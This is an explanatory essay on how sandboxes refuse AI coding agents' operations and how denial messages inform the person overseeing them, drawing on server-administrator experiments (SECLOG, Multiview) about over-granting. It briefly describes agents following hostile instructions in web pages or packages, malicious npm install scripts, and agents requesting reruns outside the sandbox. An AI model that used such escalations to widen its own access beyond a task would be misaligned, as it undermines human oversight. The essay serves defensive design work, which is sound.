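# Denial Messages That Tell a Person What an AI Agent Was Refused and Why

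## What a denial has to tell the person overseeing an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands and calling tools. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, might edit files, install software and run tests on the developer's computer or a rented server. The model acts through a program called a harness, which runs its commands, returns the results to it and shows prompts to the user. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are both harnesses.

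Developers and their employers limit what AI agents can reach because agents make mistakes and may follow hostile instructions in a web page or software package. A permission system is any mechanism that decides whether a requested operation may go ahead. A sandbox is a permission system that enforces a boundary on the files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. When a sandbox blocks an agent, somebody has to decide whether the refusal should stand and, if not, how much to allow. They usually decide from a few lines of text, and evidence from system administrators indicates that naming the missing privilege in that text changes the decision.

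Vendors' manuals, published source code and one recent benchmark document the mechanisms that deliver a refusal to the person overseeing an AI agent, but none of them measures human decisions.

### From command to error

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add date formatting to an online shop. The agent picks a library and runs `npm install`. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, downloads other people's code from a public registry. The sandbox on the developer's computer has no rule allowing connections to the registry's host, registry.npmjs.org, so the installation fails.

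A sandbox refuses operations, and one command that an agent runs can trigger many of them. According to npm's documentation, `npm install` installs a package and everything it depends on. To do this, npm opens network connections, writes into a folder called node_modules and updates the files that record the project's dependencies. Any of these operations can fail on its own. The operations also change between versions. Until July 2026, npm ran scripts that came with the dependencies, and those scripts could open connections and write files themselves. npm 12 runs them only if the project allows it, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

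A harness can check the text of a command before running it, but only a layer beneath the harness can check the operations as they happen. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks a command against permission rules before running it, and its sandbox restricts the running process and every process it starts, however harmless the command looked.

The operating system itself refuses file access, but network connections are checked by a separate program. A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each requested host name against lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. Codex also has network access off by default, and installs fail without it, according to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*.

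When an action is blocked, the program gets back an error code. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve coding agents in deliberately locked-down Linux environments and documents which code each block returns. The agents were not told about the policy, so they met each limit as an ordinary runtime failure. The table below lists the common codes and the explanation npm 9.2.0 prints for each, taken from Debian's *error-message.js*.

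| Code | Standard phrase | Common cause in a sandbox | npm's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPERM | Operation not permitted | An act that needs a privilege the process lacks, such as mounting a filesystem | The user probably lacks permission for the file; try again as root |
| EACCES | Permission denied | File permissions that shut out the process's account | Same as for EPERM |
| EROFS | Read-only file system | A write outside the directories that the sandbox leaves writable | Virtualized file systems often give this error |
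| HTTP 403 | Forbidden | A proxy that does not allow the requested host | A security policy forbids the package version, or the user has no access to the server |

According to the Arch Linux manual page, the codes beginning with E are names for numbers that the operating system returns, and a library function turns each number into its phrase. Neither the number nor the phrase includes the file's path or the rule behind the refusal. An HTTP 403 response can include more detail because it can carry a body. In an example from MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, the body reads "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role." The proxy that Davidovich and colleagues used sent only the 403. A refusal with only a code or a stock phrase is a bare error.

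A bare 403 does not identify which system refused the request, because the sandbox's proxy, a company's proxy and the registry can all send one. In the forum thread *Npm install camunda-external-task-client-js*, a user looking at npm's 403 text guessed that a local workflow engine lacked access, then wondered about the http address, and then found that npm had no proxy settings. In another thread, *Get 403 ERR when trying to download packages*, people whose rented servers all got 403s suspected that the registry's network provider had banned their whole address range.

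Other refusals can look like network errors or even successful connections. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, many database drivers and similar tools ignore the proxy and fail with a message such as "Could not resolve host", even when the host is on the allowed list. E2B's *Internet access*, documentation for a sandbox service, warns that a blocked connection may appear to succeed from inside the sandbox, because the firewall has to accept the connection before it can identify the destination.

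The program then prints its own explanation of the failure. npm's explanations are guesses that suit an ordinary computer better than a sandbox. The one for a 403 is roughly right, but the one for EROFS suggests a cause other than the sandbox. The advice for EPERM and EACCES is worse because it suggests using root, an account with nearly unlimited rights, when the refused operation may have been a write to one directory. If the file is in npm's own cache, npm attributes the error to an old bug and offers a `sudo chown` command that changes the ownership of the entire cache folder. A separate npm help page has less drastic fixes for EACCES, such as moving the default install directory into the user's home folder.

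The harness passes all this output to the agent, which reports to the person in its own words, and that report may be all the person reads. javabrett (2026), a contributor to the open-source sandbox that Claude Code builds on, described users who hit a blocked domain and "saw only a 403 or a failed tool call". According to Claude Code's documentation, the harness adds the denied host to the command's result, where the agent reads it, but the person may still depend on the agent to pass it on.

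### The parts of a denial message

A denial message is the text or structured data that reports a refusal after a program has attempted the operation. Four parts matter for the decision:

- The operation is the single act that the system refused, such as writing, connecting or deleting. In the example it is opening a network connection.
- The target is the file, network address, table or other resource at which the program aimed the operation. Here it is registry.npmjs.org, port 443.
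- The subject is the account or process whose request the system refused: the npm process, running under the developer's account.
- The missing authority is the specific permission whose absence, or the specific rule whose presence, caused the refusal. Here the sandbox's list of allowed domains has no entry for the registry.

Even when one developer runs one agent, a denial has to name the subject, here the program that made the request, if rules apply to particular programs. Fedele, in *Running Claude Code in a network sandbox*, describes a policy that let git reach one address and the download tool curl another, and refused every other pairing. Each 403 identified the missing pair of program and address, and a round of fixing took about a minute. The denial also has to name the target that was actually refused. In the same post, a download from an allowed mirror failed because the mirror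 redirected it to an Amazon storage address that the policy did not cover. Someone who knew only that the mirror download had failed would have checked a rule that was already correct.

The missing authority is the hardest part to reconstruct afterwards. Codex's proxy attaches a header to its 403 responses, and *codex-network-proxy* lists the possible values, among them "blocked-by-allowlist" and "blocked-by-denylist". With the first, the host is merely absent from a list, perhaps because nobody had needed it yet. The second means that somebody banned it. A developer might reasonably fix an omission alone and ought to ask before overturning a ban. (Sandboxes have other ways of recovering what the code omits, with mixed results.)

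The person also needs to know who, if anyone, can grant the permission. When a company locks Claude Code's list of allowed domains, only an administrator can add a host. Unless file isolation is turned off entirely, no setting lets a sandboxed command write to Claude Code's own settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. A developer who doesn't know about these restrictions may spend a while adding rules that have no effect.

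### Approval prompts and refusals by the model

UT Austin's slides distinguish the boundary, which determines what an agent can touch, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an operation before it runs. A denial message comes after an operation has failed, and the command may be half finished. For example, npm may already have written some files when a later connection fails.

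A denial often leads to an escalation, which is a request for wider access than the agent has now. For example, after the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code's agent may ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. In the mode where people approve actions by hand, this request appears as a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". A person who reads only the prompt is deciding whether to run the whole command with the user's full access to files and network, although the sandbox refused only one connection.

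A model's own refusal to help is different from a permission denial. Models decline some requests on safety grounds, and providers run classifiers that can cut off a response. Davidovich and colleagues found such interventions in 98 trials, affecting five of their twelve agents, and they did not become more frequent as the security policy tightened. Granting more file or network access would not have prevented them. An agent's report that it "was not allowed" to do something could describe either case, so the report has to identify what blocked the action.

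### What the person can do, and two ways to get it wrong

Faced with a denial, the person overseeing the agent has five choices:

- Let the refusal stand, and have the agent carry on without the operation or stop.
- Allow the operation once. In one of its modes, Claude Code can open a list of hosts for a single command and close them when it ends.
- Allow something narrower than the agent asked for. If the agent wants to rerun the installation with no sandbox, the person can decline and add one host to the allowed list.
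- Allow it permanently. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" to Claude Code's network prompt saves a rule for future sessions. A plain "Yes" lasts for the rest of the current one.
- Change the task, for instance by telling the agent to use a date library that the project already has.

An over-grant is a fix that permits more than the refused operation needed, and it is easy to make one by accident. In Claude Code, a saved rule that approves a command also lets it be rerun outside the sandbox without another prompt, unless the user has disabled such reruns or added a rule that forces a question. A developer who tires of prompts and allows every npm command has therefore also allowed installs to be rerun outside the sandbox. Preset policies can lead to over-grants too. Docker's *Policies* describes one preset that blocks all outbound traffic, one that allows a list of common services including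 package managers, and one that in effect allows everything. Someone who is refused under the first may switch to the last when the second would be enough.

Socket, a security vendor, reports that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit the npm registry since late 2025 ran at install time. npm 12's new default blocks much of this, but a project can still allow install scripts, and outside the sandbox those scripts run with all of the developer's access.

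The opposite error is to block legitimate work. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, seven of 89 benchmark tasks could not be completed within the rules, so an agent was bound to fail them until someone changed the policy or the task. Of 2,051 trials with complete records, 675 included at least one refusal. Network refusals, like the one in the npm example, affected the most trials.

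Here is the example as a bare error, in the form an agent might relay it:

```
npm install failed: 403 Forbidden
```

And here is an invented message with all the parts:

```
The sandbox on this computer refused a network connection.
Operation:         open a connection
Target:            registry.npmjs.org, port 443
Subject:           npm, started by the agent's command "npm install"
Missing authority: registry.npmjs.org is not in your allowed
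                   domains. You can change this list.
```

With only the bare error, the person can let the refusal stand or rerun the whole command without the sandbox, either once or always, because neither choice requires knowing what failed. They can't allow just the blocked host without investigating further, because the error doesn't name it. They also can't tell whether changing the task would help. A different library might work if the registry refused one particular package, but it will fail in the same way if the sandbox blocked access to the registry.

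The full message supports all five choices and lets the person notice when the target is wrong. A connection to registry.npmjs.org is expected during `npm install`, but a connection to an unfamiliar host, perhaps from a dependency's install script, is worth checking before anyone allows it. If the person saw only "403 Forbidden", they couldn't tell these two denials apart.

The full message identifies the host but not the package. A rule that allows the registry's host allows every package on it, including malicious ones, so a developer who wants only the date library still has to check that library.

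## A controlled test of naming the missing privilege in server logs

The system administrators who run an organization's servers dealt with unwanted refusals long before AI agents existed. When a user reports that a file won't download or a database query fails, the administrator has to find the cause and change a setting. Xu, Naing and colleagues studied how administrators handle these reports in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). The study covered 486 real cases, some from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues in *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2026). Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023), quote the 2017 study's main result, that 38.1% of the problems ended in an insecure change that granted too much access. The rate for all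 refusals may well be lower, because administrators rarely post about problems they fix quickly.

Administrators made many of the insecure changes by trial and error, altering one setting after another until the complaint went away. Xu and colleagues argue that a basic reason was that the software gave them too little feedback. Shen and colleagues' conference slides, citing the 2017 study, report that 87.0% of administrators checked the logs, where the server records events, and 1.6% looked at source code.

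In one real case, a user could not download a video from a file-transfer server and saw only the message "550 Permission Denied". The cause was a pattern in the deny_file setting, which blocks files by name. The administrator first tried several other changes, some of which opened the server to more users.

Forum cases can't establish that the vague message caused the bad fix. Perhaps the problems with vague messages are also the harder ones, or the administrators who post about them are less experienced. Shen and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these explanations by giving different messages for the same problem. (Zhou is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

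### What five server programs log when they refuse access

Before changing any messages, Shen and colleagues examined the existing ones in five open-source server programs: the web server Apache httpd, the database PostgreSQL, the file-transfer servers vsftpd and ProFTPD, and the network file server NFS-Ganesha. They searched the source code for places where each program can refuse access. Two inspectors then independently noted what each message contained and discussed their differences until they agreed.

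They looked for the subject, the action and the object, or target. The action is usually the operation, such as reading a file, but in a database it is the privilege the operation requires. A PostgreSQL message that includes the action therefore names the missing privilege.

| Program | Refusal points with no message at the normal logging level | Messages without the subject | Messages without the action | Messages without the object |
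|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache httpd | 35.4% | 88.7% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 22.2% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 28.6% |
| vsftpd | 14.1% | 96.7% | 32.7% | 75.4% |
| NFS-Ganesha | 64.7% | 37.5% | 0% | 25.0% |
| ProFTPD | 43.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All five pooled | 32% | 82% | 40% | 25% |

The pooled row adds up the paper's counts, which imply about 1,050 refusal points and 719 messages. (The slides have different counts for two of the programs, which raise the top of the range for missing messages from 64.7% to 70.5%.) The counts are of places in the code, so a check that refuses a thousand requests a day counts the same as one that never refuses any.

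Some of the silent points produce a message at the debug level, a more detailed log setting that administrators normally leave off. To see the message, an administrator has to know it exists, restart the server with debugging on and then reproduce the refusal.

When a message does exist, it may cover several causes. Apache can refuse a request because of the visitor's IP address, the type of request or an environment variable, but it logs the same authorization failure for each. PostgreSQL reports "permission denied for table" followed by the table's name, but not which of PostgreSQL's 12 privileges the user lacked.

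The programs usually had the missing facts to hand. At 692 of the 719 points with messages, or 96%, the relevant information was available in the same function as the check. The slides include a typical line from PostgreSQL:

```
aclresult = pg_class_aclcheck(TableID, GetUserId(), ACL_SELECT);
```

The line checks whether the current user has the SELECT privilege, which allows reading, on a particular table. The user, the privilege and the table are all available there, but the template prints only one of them.

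Developers do improve these messages, but slowly and after the fact. Shen and colleagues counted 245 changes that added refusal messages and 3,792 that revised them in the four programs with a public change history. The second number probably overstates the effort because it includes every later change to a logging line, according to *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022), the dissertation that includes the same research. Some of those changes could have only reformatted the line.

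### How SECLOG finds checks and chooses what to log

Fixing hundreds of messages by hand is slow, so Shen and colleagues built SECLOG, a tool that reads a program's code without running it and reports where refusal messages are missing or incomplete. It works in four steps:

1. Developers list the functions that check access. The list is short because programs reuse the same few functions. PostgreSQL has 34, the most of the ten programs that the researchers tried. Developers also supply a small function that tells a refusal from an approval by the value that the check returns.
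2. SECLOG finds every place that calls one of the listed functions. It compares the code after each call with the developers' rule to identify the branch that the program takes when it refuses.
3. It searches for an existing message on that branch, inside the checking function and up to three levels up the chain of callers. If it finds none, it marks the place for a new message.
4. It selects the variables to log. Starting from the value that signals a refusal, it works backwards through the code and keeps only the variables that could have affected that value.

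The fourth step keeps the messages short. Logging everything passed to the check would be simpler, but a single request object in Apache has more than 100 fields, most of them irrelevant to a given refusal. Working backwards also distinguishes between different causes of failure in the same function. For example, a function in the Cherokee web server can fail because it could not create a directory or because it lacked permission to use an existing one, and SECLOG selects different variables for each.

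SECLOG then traces the selected variables back to any configuration settings that supplied them. For example, when vsftpd fails to open a network port, the tool adds the settings that define the allowed port range.

A developer still has to write the sentence. Three developers who tried this from SECLOG's output took 4.33 minutes per message on average.

The researchers ran SECLOG on the five audited programs and five others. It found 380 places that needed a new message and improved 540 existing messages (the sum of the paper's tables; the abstract has 550). Among those 540, the number that included the subject rose from 9 to 464, the number with the action from 267 to 480, and the number with the object from 454 to 509.

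Some log messages are still incomplete because the access check never uses the missing information. About a quarter of the PostgreSQL messages did not include a privilege, since the code only checked whether the user owned the table. Apache sometimes checks a file through a numeric handle, and SECLOG could not recover the file's name from it.

The projects' developers accepted 70 of the 114 improvements that the researchers submitted. That rate is slightly inflated because the researchers prioritized developers who had responded to their first submissions. The overhead depends on how often a server denies requests. On a university website where 13% of requests failed for lack of access, Apache became 4.7% slower and its error log grew by about a quarter. On another site, where 0.6% of requests failed for that reason, the slowdown was too small to measure.

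### Thirty-two administrators and six refusals

Shen and colleagues recruited 32 working professionals through the two servers' mailing lists and Slack workspaces and through Reddit forums for administrators, then randomly assigned them to two groups of 16. One group worked with the original software and the other with SECLOG's enhanced messages, and nothing else differed.

Each participant logged in to a remote server and tried to solve six problems, three in vsftpd and three in PostgreSQL, which the researchers had taken from real posts. Before each set of three, participants had 30 minutes to read a guide with the relevant parts of the manual, and then solved a warm-up problem that did not count. The problems came in random order, and participants had up to 30 minutes for each. The researchers recorded every command and classed a fix as insecure if it gave the blocked user or anyone else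 more access than the problem required.

The table shows the results, with the safe fixes as Shen describes them. Each number is out of 16 people.

| Problem | Safe fix | Insecure fixes, original message | Insecure fixes, enhanced message | Unfinished, original message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vsftpd: a mistyped pattern in deny_file blocks a download | Delete the pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| vsftpd: a login fails because root does not own the user's configuration file | Make root the owner | 6 | 0 | 9 |
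| vsftpd: a directory listing fails because another program is using the port | Widen the port range | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PostgreSQL: the user lacks USAGE on a schema (a group of tables) and INSERT on a table | Grant those two privileges | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL: the user lacks EXECUTE on a function | Grant EXECUTE on that function | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| PostgreSQL: the user lacks REFERENCES on a table | Grant REFERENCES on that table | 8 | 0 | 1 |
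| All 96 tasks per group | | 27 (28%) | 1 (1%) | 17 (18%) |

Administrators made an insecure change in 28% of tasks with the original messages and in 1% with the enhanced ones. The enhanced group finished every task. The original group left 18 tasks unfinished according to the paper's text, or 17 by adding up the entries in its table, a difference too small to matter. If no task was both insecure and unfinished, 52 of the original group's 96 tasks ended in a safe repair, compared with 95 of 96 in the enhanced group.

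Each person did six of the 96 tasks, so the tasks are not independent, and one careless administrator could account for several bad fixes. Looking at one problem at a time avoids this. On the REFERENCES problem, the split was 8 of 16 against 0 of 16. If the message made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 400 experiments, by Fisher's exact test. The first PostgreSQL problem had the same split. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be chance, even though the sample is small.

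The enhanced messages also cut diagnosis time by 64.2%, but this figure is less reliable. The researchers excluded insecure fixes from the time comparison, and nearly all of those came from one group, so the people left in that group were no longer a random half of the participants. On the other hand, they counted unfinished tasks as taking 30 minutes, which understates how long the original group would have needed. The difference in time was statistically significant for every problem except the mistyped pattern.

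### The REFERENCES privilege

The REFERENCES problem is the clearest case of a vague message leading to an over-grant. A foreign key is a column whose values must match values in another table, such as a customer number that must exist in the table of customers. In PostgreSQL, a user who creates a table with a foreign key needs the REFERENCES privilege on the table that the key points to. Shen gives an example from a related survey, here in shortened form:

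```
CREATE TABLE tableA (
  customer_id INT,
  FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES tableB (customer_id)
);
```

An account named staff runs this command, and PostgreSQL refuses it because staff lacks REFERENCES on tableB. The original message reports a denied permission but not which one. Few administrators use REFERENCES often, and the command looks as if it is about creating something. Some participants therefore granted CREATE, or SELECT, and tried again. When that failed, they granted everything. Half of the group ended up with the second of these two commands instead of the first:

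```
GRANT REFERENCES ON tableB TO staff;
GRANT ALL ON tableB TO staff;
```

Either command makes the error disappear. The second also lets staff change and delete the data in tableB, and no later error alerts anyone to the mistake.

A GRANT command specifies a privilege, a target and a subject. An administrator who knows all three can immediately write a narrow grant. One who doesn't know the privilege can either guess repeatedly or write ALL, which is certain to include it. Over-granting is a sensible way to end the search if nobody will check how much the administrator granted.

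The other insecure fixes fit this account. In Shen and colleagues' list of what each person in the original group did, 20 of the 27 insecure fixes were in PostgreSQL. Of these, 18 granted too many privileges, usually with ALL. Only five covered too many targets, for instance by granting INSERT on every table in the schema (three did both). None gave access to an additional user. The PostgreSQL messages that SECLOG improved had originally included the object but not the privilege. Administrators mostly over-granted in the part of the command that the messages had omitted.

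vsftpd has no single command that fixes any refusal, and there vague messages more often left people stuck. The original group failed to finish 14 of its 48 vsftpd tasks but only 3 of its 48 PostgreSQL tasks. In the worst case, the login problem, the original message read "config file not owned by correct user, or not a file". vsftpd has a main configuration file and can have one for each user, and many participants inspected the main one, which was fine. Nine ran out of time. Four others deleted the setting that makes vsftpd read the individual files at all, which got the user in but discarded every user's custom settings. One made the file readable and writable by every account on the machine. The enhanced message named root as the required owner and gave the file's full path, and all 16 people who saw it made the safe fix.

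For an agent, rerunning `npm install` outside the sandbox is the counterpart of PostgreSQL's GRANT ALL, since it works whichever operation the sandbox refused.

### Which part of the message did the work

The experiment compared whole messages, and the enhanced ones differed from the originals in several ways. In the download problem, SECLOG added the deny_file setting to the message. This identifies the line to edit, which helps more than a statement of who was refused what. In the port problem, the original message was just the name of an internal function, vsf_sysutil_bind, and the enhanced one added detail about the failure. One participant said the old messages were written so that only "the original developers of the software would understand". A fair test of any one field would need a third group whose message contained only that field, and the study had no such group.

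In the three PostgreSQL problems, the original message already named the table or function, so the new message mainly added the privilege and the user. Naming the user probably helped less, because none of the insecure PostgreSQL fixes applied to the wrong account. Naming the privilege is therefore the most likely cause of the drop from 20 insecure fixes to 1 in those problems. This is an inference from the pattern of mistakes, and it would be weaker in a system where administrators are often unsure which account made the request.

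The researchers also surveyed administrators about individual variables. They showed them a refusal, listed SECLOG's variables and two picked at random from nearby code, and asked how helpful each would be on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 108 responses, SECLOG's variables averaged 3.63 for Apache, 3.88 for vsftpd and 4.25 for PostgreSQL, while the random ones averaged between 1.22 and 1.43. Respondents rated the table, the required privilege and the user as very helpful. The survey therefore supports leaving out irrelevant detail but doesn't rank those three fields. It also measures what administrators think would help them rather than what they do.

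Interviews after the experiment have a similar weakness. Participants who had granted ALL said they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the enhanced message, but they said this after the researchers had shown them that message, which more or less contains the answer.

One objection is that the experiment may show only that people do better when somebody tells them the solution. This is partly true, but it doesn't matter much for writing denial messages. The server can report which privilege it checked when it refuses a request, and the administrator would otherwise have to rediscover it. Correct information isn't always enough, though, since one person who saw the enhanced message for the EXECUTE problem still made an insecure fix.

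The choice of problems may have inflated the effect. The researchers picked common problems in two programs whose messages their tool had improved, and the original messages were poor, which left more room for improvement than in software with better messages. However, the original group's results look realistic. Insecure fixes made up about a third of the tasks it finished (27 of 79, again assuming no overlap), close to the 38.1% from the forum cases.

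### From administrators to people overseeing agents

No one in the study was overseeing an AI agent, and the effect could be weaker for people who are. The administrators read the server's messages directly and had half an hour to investigate each one. A person who relies on an agent's summary may never see the privilege or host name, and may decide within seconds. PostgreSQL also has a command that let the administrators grant exactly one privilege. If a harness only lets the person refuse or rerun the command without the sandbox, naming the blocked host does not by itself give them a narrower option.

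Other differences could make a precise message more valuable. The participants were professionals who had just read the relevant pages of the manual, and half of them still granted ALL when the message was vague. A developer who has never opened the sandbox's settings is unlikely to guess better.

The most important difference is that every refusal in the experiment was a mistake, because a legitimate user needed access and the administrators' task was to provide it. They had to work out how much to grant but never whether to grant anything. An agent's blocked request might come from a malicious package or a hostile web page, and then the right answer is to let the refusal stand. A message that makes the narrow grant easy to write makes it easy in that case too. If an attacker had been using the staff account, PostgreSQL would have refused the same command for lack of the same REFERENCES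 privilege, and the experiment did not test whether any of the 32 administrators would have asked who was running it.

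## Reports that list several fixes and what each would open up

In the PostgreSQL problems, a complete message left little doubt about the fix. Other refusals have several possible fixes, and knowing exactly what the system refused is not enough to choose between them. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) presents a tool for these cases. The tool lists different changes that would let the refused request through, along with what else each change would allow, and the administrator chooses one. The same three researchers ran the SECLOG experiment, and their participants here were again fixing servers, not overseeing AI agents.

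### A volunteer who needs one year's files

Alice, a graduate student, is volunteering in her department's admissions round and needs the 2021 applications. The web server, Apache, refuses her request. The rule responsible covers the folder for all years and admits only staff, the admission officers' group:

```
<Directory "/var/www/html/Application/">
    Require group staff
</Directory>
```

A message with all four parts would report that Apache refused to let Alice read /Application/2021/ because she is not in staff. That is accurate, but it suggests a bad fix. Adding her to staff would also let her read every other year's applications and financial records in other directories that admission officers can open.

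Shen and colleagues list four changes, each of which would solve Alice's problem:

| Change | Who gains access | What they can open |
|---|---|---|
| Add Alice to staff | Alice | Everything that staff can open, including financial records |
| Admit the graduate students' group to /Application/ | Every graduate student | Every year's applications |
| Admit the volunteers' group to /Application/ | Every volunteer | Every year's applications |
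| Admit Alice to /Application/2021/ | Alice | The 2021 applications |

The last change gives Alice only what she needs. But if the department had just hired her as an admission officer, the right fix would be to add her to staff, and Apache's denial message would have been the same. The right fix depends on her job, which Apache has no record of.

### How Multiview finds the alternatives

Multiview works on a copy of the server, so its trials don't affect the real one. It has four steps:

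1. It finds the rule responsible by switching checks off and on. A request for a web page has to pass Apache's rules and then the file system's permissions, so Multiview disables all the checks in one of them and repeats the refused request. If the request now succeeds, the cause is there. Multiview then narrows the search in a similar way to a directory or file, and finally to a single rule.
2. It relaxes that rule in different ways. It can change the subject, for instance by adding Alice to another group. It can change the action, by permitting more kinds of request, or the object, by writing a new rule for a narrower target.
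3. It discards changes that grant more than they need to.
4. It replays other requests under the old and new settings and lists those whose result differs.

The third step needs a definition of "more". Let R(c) be the set of combinations of subject, action and object that a configuration c allows. Configuration c₁ grants no more than c₂ if R(c₁) ⊆ R(c₂), that is, if c₂ allows everything c₁ allows. In an example from Shen's dissertation, a server blocks a range of IP addresses that includes a legitimate user's. Unblocking only that user's address allows less than unblocking the whole range, so Multiview drops the broader change.

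Often neither fix opens up everything the other does. Adding Alice to staff gives her access to many directories, while admitting volunteers to /Application/ opens that directory to many people. Multiview would list both and leave the administrator to compare them.

A strict reading of the definition would leave Alice only one option, the rule for her and the 2021 folder, because it allows less than any of the other three. In a similar real case, though, Multiview's report lists the one-person rule beside the broader ones, which seems sensible. Shen describes an exception for a single user and a single target as a quick patch that may add maintenance work. A department with 20 volunteers would need 20 such rules, and somebody would have to remember to delete them.

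The fourth step could take a very long time. On one university department's course website, testing every combination of user, file and operation would require 5.05 billion requests. Multiview replays only the requests that a change could affect. For three alternative fixes, that left 18,348 requests, which took 28.8 seconds.

### Twenty participants and five problems

Shen and colleagues recruited 11 professionals and 9 computer science graduate students. Each participant worked on five problems based on real cases, with Multiview's report for two or three of them, so ten people attempted each problem with the report and ten without. Everyone could read the logs and settings, use a search engine, and take up to 30 minutes per problem. A security expert then judged whether each fix was safe in its context.

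| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't download a shared file because they are in the wrong Unix group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server lacks permission to pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Users are not in the group that the server's settings require (the volunteer) | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The server's settings wrongly block an IP address | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
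| The settings combine their rules with the wrong logical operators | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All tasks | 22 of 50 (44.0%) | 1 of 50 (2.0%) |

With the report, participants also finished 62.0% faster on average, although they had more to read. (The paper's text gives the volunteer problem the label of the blocked-address problem. Its 70% figure and its description both match the wrong-group problem in the paper's table, so the volunteer appears there above.)

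Each administrator worked both with and without the report, so one careless person could not distort the comparison as much as in the SECLOG experiment. The results for single problems are less certain. By Fisher's exact test, if the report made no difference, a split like the one on the volunteer problem would turn up about once in 50 experiments, and one like that on the logical operators about once in 12. But four such splits in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

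Seven people made eight mistakes on the volunteer problem, of three kinds. Four people added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, and two opened the pages to all students. Two never found the cause and loosened the folder's file permissions, which had nothing to do with the refusal. A message naming the rule might have helped the last two, but probably not the four who used the officers' group, because they had evidently found the rule already.

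For the directory problem, Apache logged the file's full path and the message "search permissions are missing on a component of the path". On Linux, a program needs search permission, also called execute permission, on every directory above the file it wants to open. Three of the ten people without the report looked the message up online and copied a forum command that gave every account on the machine this permission on all the directories involved.

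Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that administrators can make insecure fixes even with log messages. It is, but the message also included only the file and the kind of permission, not which directory lacked the permission or which account needed it. The forum command works without either fact because it covers all the directories and accounts, much as GRANT ALL covers every privilege.

Only one participant who had the report made an insecure fix, adding the volunteer to the admission officers' group. According to Shen and colleagues, he followed his intuition and ignored the analysis of what else the change would allow.

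Like the SECLOG experiment, the study tested several kinds of information together. It can't separate the effects of showing people the relevant settings, the rule behind the refusal, the possible changes and their side effects. People may have simply copied a command, since Multiview's reports can include ready-made ones. The volunteer problem offers a hint that they did more than copy. If its report listed the same four changes as the table above, nine out of ten people passed over the option of adding the volunteer to staff.

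### The costs of a full report

Multiview prints one line for each combination of user, operation and file whose result a fix would change, so the list of side effects can be very long in a large organization. The list of fixes can also be long. In one real case, Apache's account lacked permission on both a directory and a file inside it. Multiview found three ways to fix each, which made nine combinations, and a tenth option that fixed both at once.

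*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shortens such lists. It groups the affected requests by directory, file suffix, user group and type of action, so a thousand newly readable files in one folder become a single line. It also puts dangerous changes first, using simple rules such as whether a file name ends in ".sql", which suggests a copy of a database. In 193 public packages of web software, the tool found 874 risky changes and marked 168 as dangerous. The other 706 could still be harmful, because the tool could not tell whether the files they exposed were sensitive. A change that exposed the department's financial records could easily be among them.

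Replaying old logs is a simpler way to find side effects. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that tests the last 90 days of access attempts against the current and proposed policies and reports differences such as "access gained". The tool fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. A more serious problem for judging a grant is that logs contain only what people have tried. If Alice has never tried to open the financial records, replaying the logs will not reveal that joining staff would let her open them. In tests on five real systems, Xiang and colleagues found that replaying logs identified between 0% and 80% of the affected requests, while generating requests from lists of users, files and actions identified all of them.

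Before requests can be generated, somebody has to build a model of the system. For Multiview, developers wrote between 186 lines of code (for the Squid proxy) and 482 (for Apache) to describe each program's settings and the ways to relax them. Administrators may also have to supply the lists of users and files. If the developers left out a way to relax a rule, it will be missing from the report too. Multiview also can't faithfully replay rules that depend on the time of day or the rate of requests.

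Shen and colleagues tried Multiview on 112 real cases from forums and mailing lists, and it failed to diagnose 23. Thirteen of these had causes in a component that the tool did not cover, six had causes in third-party modules, and four were syntax errors. They had already excluded 74 other cases because the posts gave no concrete cause to reproduce, so the success rate on the cases administrators face could well be lower than 89 in 112.

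Twelve of the 23 failures involved SELinux, a security layer in Linux that enforces its own rules beneath the application, much as a sandbox does. SELinux produces its own short reports, and an example in Red Hat's *Analyzing SELinux denial messages* names the program, the operation and the file in one sentence. It then suggests, with a confidence score of 86.2, reporting a bug if the program should not need this access and, if desired, no longer logging the attempts, which would still be refused.

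Multiview assumes that the request was legitimate, so it never suggests leaving a refusal in place. A report on an agent's blocked request should include that option. Shen and colleagues propose handling the SELinux cases by adding audit2allow, a tool that can turn a logged denial into a rule allowing the denied access. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* advises against trying this tool first, because the cause is often a wrongly labelled file.

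An organization could also write down in advance what must stay forbidden. In *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025), a language model repairs faulty access policies for Amazon's cloud, and a logic solver checks each repair against lists of requests that the policy must allow and must deny. If the deny list included Alice reading the financial records, the check would reject the staff fix without anyone having to study its side effects. But the check catches only the forbidden requests that somebody thought to list, and CloudFix returns a single repair rather than several to choose from.

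### What would fit in a short message

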